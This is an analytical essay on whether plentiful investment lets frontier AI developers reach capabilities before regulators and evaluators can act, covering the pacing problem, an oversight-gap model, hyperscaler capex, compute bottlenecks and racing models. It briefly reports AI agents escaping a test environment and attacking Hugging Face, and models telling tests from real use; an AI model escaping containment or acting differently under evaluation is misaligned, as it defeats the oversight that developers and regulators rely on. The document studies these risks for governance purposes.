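# Capital intensity and the speed at which AI developers can outrun oversight

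## What it means to outrun oversight

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. A few companies build these models at great expense, and in 2026 investors readily supply the money. Governments and independent researchers try to find out what each new model can do and to restrain the dangerous ones. A developer outruns oversight when it reaches a new capability well before anyone outside the company can assess it and act on it. Plentiful money might lengthen this delay by speeding up the developer, or shorten it by paying for testing. The delay could also have causes that have little to do with finance.

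### Developers, evaluators and regulators

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California gave the term a legal meaning in 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training that modifies the model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.

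Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and buy or rent it as specialised chips in data centres. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Independent researchers cannot afford to repeat work on that scale. The leading companies also keep internal systems that are more capable than their public ones, so outsiders may be studying a model that its developer has already surpassed.

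Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. These evaluators depend on developers for access, including the length of the access window, the time an outside evaluator has with a model before its release. Developers can also decide what evaluators look at. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

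Regulators enforce binding rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop as held by different bodies, with no structure connecting them. Evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

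### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

People worried about law lagging behind technology long before large language models. In 1986 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, thought that technology was changing faster than the legal structure around it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes what it calls the pacing problem, in which knowledge and technology accumulate at an accelerating rate while law and ethics do not keep up. Regulations often describe a technology as it used to be.

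The law falls behind for two reasons. First, legislators write rules for present conditions. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it tied a graduated series of duties to the ozone standard then in force, even though the act required the environmental agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed. Second, legal institutions have become slower, because agencies must produce more analysis before issuing a rule and lawsuits take a long time. In 2001, the US appeals court hearing the Microsoft antitrust case remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry", because it was judging conduct that was six years old.

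Not everyone objects to technology outrunning oversight. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes wrote that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) notes that Downes generally welcomed this lag and saw it as more like a pacing benefit than a pacing problem. A lag does harm only where timely rules would have prevented some damage.

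The EU's AI Act shows how AI development can outrun oversight. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. In December 2023 negotiators were still arguing over how to fit frontier models into the Act, as Tekla Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, though this forecast does not identify what drives the speed.

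The Collingridge dilemma concerns information more than speed. David Collingridge set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Society could still control a technology early in its life, but nobody knows enough about its harms at that stage to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". This would be true even of a technology that developed slowly, because businesses and users build their habits around it while the evidence comes in. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait.

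The record is less bleak than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that controls often arrive late and then catch up. For example, manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began to reduce their emissions. The article counts late control as a success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, and that condition matters a good deal for AI.

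### Measuring the oversight gap

The oversight gap is the time between a developer reaching a capability and overseers being able to assess it and act on it. Write t_c for the date on which the developer reaches the capability and t_o for the date on which overseers can act. Then

G = t_o − t_c

and G, in the simplest case, is the sum of four delays: noticing, testing, deciding and enforcing. The UCLA article divides the control of risk into knowledge and the capacity to intervene, and the four delays fall under the same two heads. Noticing and testing produce knowledge. Deciding and enforcing depend on law, staff and political support.

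The events behind the Hugging Face attack show that noticing a problem can take a long time, even for people with full access. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. They treat this as one case, not as a general rate. Outsiders learn later still. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but both deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, so they don't limit how long discovery takes. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months.

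Evaluators then have to establish what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that existing tests do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release, and that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before. A test can therefore finish on schedule but show little about what the model can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it in a review defined in advance. They chose to time the check rather than the effort to understand the model because that effort may never end.

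The mismatch in speed between developers and overseers is largest when overseers have to decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. An agency that already has the necessary powers can move much faster than a parliament that has to create them.

A rule can exist for some time before anyone can enforce it. The EU's rules for providers of general-purpose models took effect in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

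The delays need not occur in sequence. Evaluators can test unfinished models, and legislators can grant powers before anyone needs them. If overseers prepare well enough, t_o comes before t_c and G is negative.

An invented example shows how faster development affects G. Suppose a developer starts a research programme in month 0 and reaches a worrying capability in month 18. Overseers take two months to notice, three to test, five to decide and two to enforce, so t_o falls in month 30 and G is 12 months. Now suppose more money lets the developer reach the same capability in month 12. The table shows three possible outcomes.

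| Invented case (month in which each step ends) | Capability (t_c) | Noticing | Testing | Deciding | Enforcing (t_o) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 18 | 20 | 23 | 28 | 30 | 12 |
| Faster developer, decision waits for a law due in month 28 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 28 | 30 | 18 |
| Faster developer, overseers take as long as before over each step | 12 | 14 | 17 | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Faster developer, noticing and testing each a month quicker | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 10 |

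The developer gains the same six months in every case, so whether G grows, stays the same or shrinks depends on what the overseers do. In general, the change in G is the number of months by which t_c moves earlier minus the number by which t_o moves earlier, so faster development widens G only when t_o does not move earlier by as much. Steps that follow their own schedules, such as legislative sessions, annual budgets and recruitment, are the concern because they don't happen sooner when a capability arrives early.

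A constant G can also do harm. A 12-month gap spans two new generations of models if the developer releases one every six months, and four if it releases one every three months. Rosenbacke and colleagues use "review debt" to mean the findings and uncertainties that remain open while the developer trains or releases the next generation. They also warn against reading too much into the clocks alone, since a sound review need not take less time than training.

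### Expensive technology and plentiful money

Capital intensity is easy to confuse with abundant financing. Capital intensity is how much capital it takes to produce a given result, here a frontier model and the service that runs on it. Financing is abundant when developers can raise nearly all the money they can use, regardless of their current profits.

Capital intensity is different from access to financing. A nuclear power station is capital-intensive because its owner spends billions over many years before selling any electricity, but nuclear builders rarely have plenty of money, because lenders worry about delays and overruns. A consumer app may need only a few programmers and some rented servers to launch, yet investors hoping for a huge market can give the company far more than the software costs, and the company spends the difference on advertising and discounts. Capital intensity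 changes slowly, along with the technology, while financing depends on the mood of investors and can disappear within a year.

Collingridge thought that capital intensity made a technology harder to control. Genus and Stirling report that he grouped it with long lead times, large units and dependence on special infrastructure, and studied these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. When a decision about such a system turns out to be mistaken, society responds slowly and correcting it is expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* is more optimistic about nuclear power, where monitoring is easier because competent organisations run a relatively small number of plants. Both observations can be right, since reversing a technology is different from monitoring it, but neither has much to do with how easily the builder can raise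 money.

Abundant financing also lets a developer order chips early, pursue several lines of research at once and release a product years before it pays for itself. Frontier AI in 2026 is both expensive and well funded, so high spending on data centres does not by itself show whether the expense or the funding is affecting oversight.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim that abundant financing widens G depends on two conditions. First, money must bring t_c forward by buying compute and staff that the developer would otherwise have had to wait for. Second, t_o must move forward by less, either because overseers' budgets and legal calendars do not keep up with investment or because developers spend some of their money on delaying and weakening rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues come close to this view, arguing that investors have priced speed and not risk, and that the sums already committed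 prevent the companies from slowing down. This is a plausible account of incentives, but the delay from May to July that they cite took place inside one laboratory, and it does not show that money was the cause.

Competition could produce the same gap without abundant financing. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar pressure. In practice, the effects of money and competition are hard to separate, because easy financing lets more companies enter the race and stay in it.

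Technical progress might bring t_c forward at little extra cost. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Some of these are better methods, which count against the financing claim. Others let the model use more computing power when it answers, which costs money.

Political choice affects t_o. Governments may be slow because they have, in effect, chosen to be. Soares reports that the EU AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. A study by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by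 2030. Staffing this low is a budget decision, and the EU could make a different one. If developers' lobbying influences such decisions, however, money is again part of the cause.

The financing claim is stronger if capabilities arrive sooner when funding is plentiful, by more than better methods can explain, while overseers' timelines stay the same. It is stronger still if well-funded developers allow less time for testing than poorer ones under the same competitive pressure, or if the gap narrows when investors pull back. Ride-hailing and financial technology are worth examining because companies in those industries raised large sums without having to build anything as demanding as a frontier model. The claim is weaker if gaps are just as wide where funding is scarce, if rich developers use their money to get models checked sooner, or if the same developers, with the same funding, face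 a long gap under one government and a short one under another.

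## How much money goes in and what it buys

Plentiful money can widen the oversight gap only if it helps developers reach new capabilities sooner. Developers spend it mostly on compute, and a handful of very large companies own much of the supply. These hyperscalers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, run the biggest cloud data centres. They train their own models, and most also rent compute to other developers.

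### Spending by the hyperscalers

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. The four companies' combined capex was roughly $150 billion in 2023, according to their annual reports. It rose to about $250 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their combined planned capex for 2026 rose steeply between January and July and has fallen slightly since.

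| Planned capex for 2026 (billions of dollars) | In January 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

Forecasters have consistently underestimated capex. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a forecast that hyperscalers' capex would reach $632 billion in 2029, but the four companies now expect to pass that figure in 2026. Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect another substantial increase in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars that year.

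### Cash, debt and leases

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses generated, but that is getting harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, compared capex with operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests any. It covered the four companies above plus Oracle, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew by about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 per cent. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This was a simple extrapolation, and a different starting date for the cash-flow trend moved the crossing point one quarter earlier or later.

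Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after capital expenditure. Over the twelve months to the end of the third quarter, it came to $62 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter alone, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because it pays for a data centre up front but deducts the cost from its profits gradually, over the years the data centre operates.

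Oracle is in a weaker position. Its free cash flow was negative by almost $24 billion in its 2026 financial year, and it plans to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity in the next one, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Richer companies are also raising money from investors. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and that Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia sold bonds. Companies are also taking on large leases, according to FactSet (2026). Meta, for example, is putting up only 20 per cent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay to lease them when they open.

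Outside finance makes the build-out more sensitive to investors' enthusiasm for AI. When a hyperscaler paid for everything from its advertising or software business, it could have kept building if that enthusiasm fell, even though its share price would have suffered. A company that has to sell bonds every year may have to cut back its plans if investors lose interest.

### Money raised and spent by developers

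OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the data centres they use, so they need money more for rent than for buildings. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025 and another of $110 billion in February 2026. Anthropic announced rounds of $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, announced $20 billion in January 2026. According to Crunchbase, which tracks investment in start-ups, AI companies took about half of the world's venture funding in 2025.

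Much of the money goes to compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on it in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year, outpacing OpenAI's 3x* (You, 2026).

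OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how far they depend on investors. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It could not have spent at that rate without outside funding. Anthropic's dependence is less clear. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. In the third quarter, it was spending on compute at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Investors paid for Anthropic's early growth, but customers could now be covering most of its compute. A developer in that position might move just as fast without new venture capital, as long as its customers stayed.

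### Reading the totals

Capex is a poor measure of spending on frontier AI because it also covers ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter. In late 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that about 75 per cent of hyperscalers' 2026 capex would be directly tied to AI.

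Even the AI share serves many purposes besides building the most capable models. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta runs large models to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence lab) had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 10 to 15 per cent. These estimates are tentative, particularly for Google and Meta, which do not publish how they divide their chips between uses.

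Commitments also inflate the numbers. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, along with $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. Together these are more than five times its planned capex for 2026, but they are spread over many years and include energy and stock as well as data centres. Adding them to annual capex counts some equipment twice, once when Alphabet orders it and again when it pays.

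Analysts also differ on whether to count finance leases, under which a company takes on an asset and pays for it over time. Fitzgerald includes them, while Epoch AI leaves them out of its comparison with cash flow because little money changes hands when the company signs. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting totals are not directly comparable.

Money can also travel in a circle. Amazon and Nvidia invested in OpenAI's $110 billion round, and OpenAI rents Amazon's servers and uses Nvidia's chips. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer. The developer spends it all renting the cloud company's servers, and the cloud company spends $6 billion of that on new chips. Newspapers can report $10 billion in funding, $10 billion in cloud revenue, $6 billion in capex and $6 billion in chip sales. These add up to $32 billion, although only $10 billion went in. The chips are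 real and developers can train models on them, but the circle makes demand look stronger than it is, and a shock to one company would quickly reach the others.

### From a dollar to a more capable model

Most spending on AI infrastructure goes on equipment. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65 per cent of its technical investment into servers and networking gear, which it expects to last about six years, and the rest into data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

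Chips take time to arrive even when the buyer has cash. Epoch AI assumes in its supply-chain work that a factory makes the logic die, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before the chip ships. Another plant joins the die to its memory about eight weeks before shipment. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by late that year it had cut this to weeks. So a chip can be in use four to seven months after production starts, provided the factory had room for the order and a building with electricity is ready.

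Developers need a great many of these chips in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems that have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and use as much power as a medium-sized city. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 300,000 by June 2025.

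The data centres OpenAI rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough to run the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then 400,000, then 1.7 million. Computing power grew about fourfold a year while electrical capacity grew about threefold, because newer chips do more computation per unit of electricity.

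The company uses part of this compute to serve its millions of customers and the rest to develop new models, through experiments and training runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how researchers think of a possible improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and put the ideas that work into a main training run. A failure at any of these stages can hold up the rest. More compute lets researchers try more ideas at once and run each on a larger model, but they still have to judge which ideas are good.

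In August 2026, the average number of experiments per OpenAI researcher who ran any was the highest since records began in January 2025. The company says that use of its coding agents and its available compute both rose over the same period, but it cannot say how much each contributed to the increase. It also does not treat the number of experiments as a measure of progress, because the remaining work may be the hardest to speed up.

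Spending on compute has also begun to buy research labour. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. By November the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000 a year, as much as a very well-paid employee earns, although the AI costs OpenAI less than list price. Among the heaviest users, daily use reached as much as $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

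According to OpenAI's November figures, the agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Even so, a company that cannot hire enough engineers can now pay for chips to get some of the work done, so research speed depends more on money than it did a few years ago.

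The last link, from research to capability, is the hardest to measure. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They also note that scores have risen faster since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Over the same period, the world's supply of new compute grew more slowly than in 2023. Capability therefore depends on more than the number of chips sold. Better methods account for some of the difference, and the leading developers were also adding compute faster than everyone else.

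### Why compute growth slowed while spending rose

Juniewicz and You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold. Spending on data centres nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, so each dollar may seem to have started buying less.

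Simple arithmetic suggests another explanation. Growth in compute sold is roughly the growth in spending on chips multiplied by the growth in computing power per dollar:

growth in compute ≈ growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips, so its AI sales can serve as a proxy for spending. They rose more than fourfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, and their growth has since settled at about 70 per cent a year. Total compute grew sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Both rates imply that compute per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year (4 × 1.5 = 6 and 1.7 × 1.5 ≈ 2.5), so the slowdown comes almost entirely from slower growth in spending. Buyers are still adding far more dollars each year than they did in 2023, but the percentage is smaller because the base is much larger. The four hyperscalers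 increased their spending by about $160 billion from 2024 to 2025, which was more than they spent in all of 2023 but amounted to growth of only 64 per cent.

This check is rough because Nvidia is not the only seller, Epoch AI's own figure for the long-run improvement in chips is closer to 30 per cent a year than 50, and the timing of chip generations affects the result. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales in the quarter to July 2026.

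The 2.5-fold figure describes new chips. Most chips from earlier years still work, so the world's total stock grows at a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that it roughly tripled in 2025. A fall in sales growth therefore takes a while to affect the supply available to developers. Even if spending stopped rising, the stock would keep growing for years.

Li found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. When an agent works through a long task, inference (running a finished model) depends heavily on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, and newer chips are much better at this. Demand seems to be growing faster still, according to Emberson and Sevilla in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so the extra capacity has not led to a glut.

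### Where more money stops helping

Some parts of the supply chain respond to money quickly and others barely respond for a year or two. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the world's output of advanced logic dies, so they could have outbid makers of phones and laptops for more. But they used more than 90 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the logic die, so they could have gained little more of either by outbidding other buyers.

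Packaging was the first serious shortage, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the usual method, which places the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC could package roughly 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Money eased the shortage, but the new capacity took two years to build up. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on further expansion, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more.

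Memory has become scarce outside AI as well. The price of a common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to a blog post by Alderson. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that there would be "no relief until 2028". When supply cannot rise, extra money mostly pushes up prices. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and part of the increase in the hyperscalers' budgets has presumably gone to higher prices.

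Chips are no use without electricity and buildings to house them. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips in stock that he could not plug in because he lacked finished buildings with power. The investor Tunguz has collected this and similar remarks. A year later Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits on growth, and reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support.

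Alderson says construction workers are also in short supply. Experienced AI researchers are even scarcer. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered them enormous pay packages and personally delivered soup to some of them. Such offers can transform a laboratory within months, but they mostly move people from one laboratory to another, so the number of experienced researchers in the world stays about the same. AI agents may ease this shortage, but using them would make compute scarcer.

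A shortage can slow the AI industry as a whole without slowing its richest companies, because they can take a larger share of the compute. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold and Anthropic's probably grew faster than that. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor. This is about as fast as a frontier developer can get compute, because the chips were already running.

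This has a limit too. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that start with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the industry could build. Sustaining fourfold growth would require world spending on AI data centres, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy. For the next few years, though, the best-funded developers can grow faster than the bottlenecks would suggest.

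Developers also find new uses for scarce compute when they restrict a project. In August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and it confined work on the model to more secure systems. In the following week the computing power it gave to a set of training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. But the chips cost the same whether or not anybody used them, and researchers increased their experiments on other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. The restriction therefore left the total amount of experimental training almost unchanged, though this was one week at one company and the researchers may have learned less from the other models.

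## Why well-funded developers choose speed

A developer with plenty of compute can use it to reach new capabilities sooner, to do more safety research, or to serve its customers better without advancing its best model. Economists who study this choice mostly explain speed by competition between developers. Their models leave out pressure from investors, who also push developers to move fast, although a rich company may be better able to resist that pressure.

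### The racing argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

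A team that cuts its precautions slightly has a better chance of winning, but a worse chance of a good outcome if it would have won anyway. How the team weighs these depends partly on enmity, which measures how much it minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. It also depends on how widely capability varies between teams, because skipping precautions helps less when skill decides the race. If no team knows how capable anyone is, they settle at

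safety = range of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With a range of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent.

If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a team that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win.

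This model does not include money, but funding could enter it through its effect on capability. If only one team can buy more capability, its lead grows and it can be more careful. If investors' funding raises every team's capability by the same amount, the lead and the danger stay the same.

### Three developers and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds compute and a timeline to the race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Gan takes these milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adopts its judgement that the period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, meaning that people lose control of AI.

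A developer's compute in month t is

K(t) = K₀ e^(gt)

where K₀ is the amount it starts with and g is the growth rate. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year . The developer puts a share x into capability research and a share s into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second:

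dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The exponent ε is one half, so a developer needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. The term φ(F) represents how much AI helps with AI research, and it grows tenfold over the period, so progress accelerates. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to cover the other half. Evaluators who began a three-month test at the halfway point would finish it as the period ended.

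Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. A month of it at the usual share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which accumulates while people use it. k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which depends on how far capability advances, not on how quickly. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Going slower adds months of exposure, but it also means more safety knowledge at each level of capability. With Gan's numbers the second effect is larger, so delay lowers the chance of catastrophe.

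The developers go fast anyway because there is a commercial prize. If developer n reaches the end of the period in month T_n, its chance of winning is

p_n = e^(−κT_n) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the developers)

where κ measures how much the market rewards a head start. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

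Suppose one of N developers is considering a month's delay. It would lose some of its chance at the prize and get its profits later, while the safety benefit would be shared with everyone else. It therefore accepts the delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, which Gan puts at one half. For three developers this comes to 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. A common rule that slowed all three equally would not change anyone's chance of the prize, so the delay would be worth accepting if it lowered the hazard by only 0.25 per cent.

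| Case | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Only one of the two headline figures, the 69 months, is a result. Gan assumed the 18 months and chose κ so that racing developers would put half of their compute into research. The exercise still shows that impatience and the shared hazard cannot explain such a fast race by themselves, since together they account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 per cent. The prize's share of the danger is less certain. Removing the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but if each developer already counted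 all the hazard it creates, the prize would explain only 39 per cent of the original gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

A developer that slows down alone achieves little. If it cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the level under the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 per cent. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which lets each company choose its own speed.

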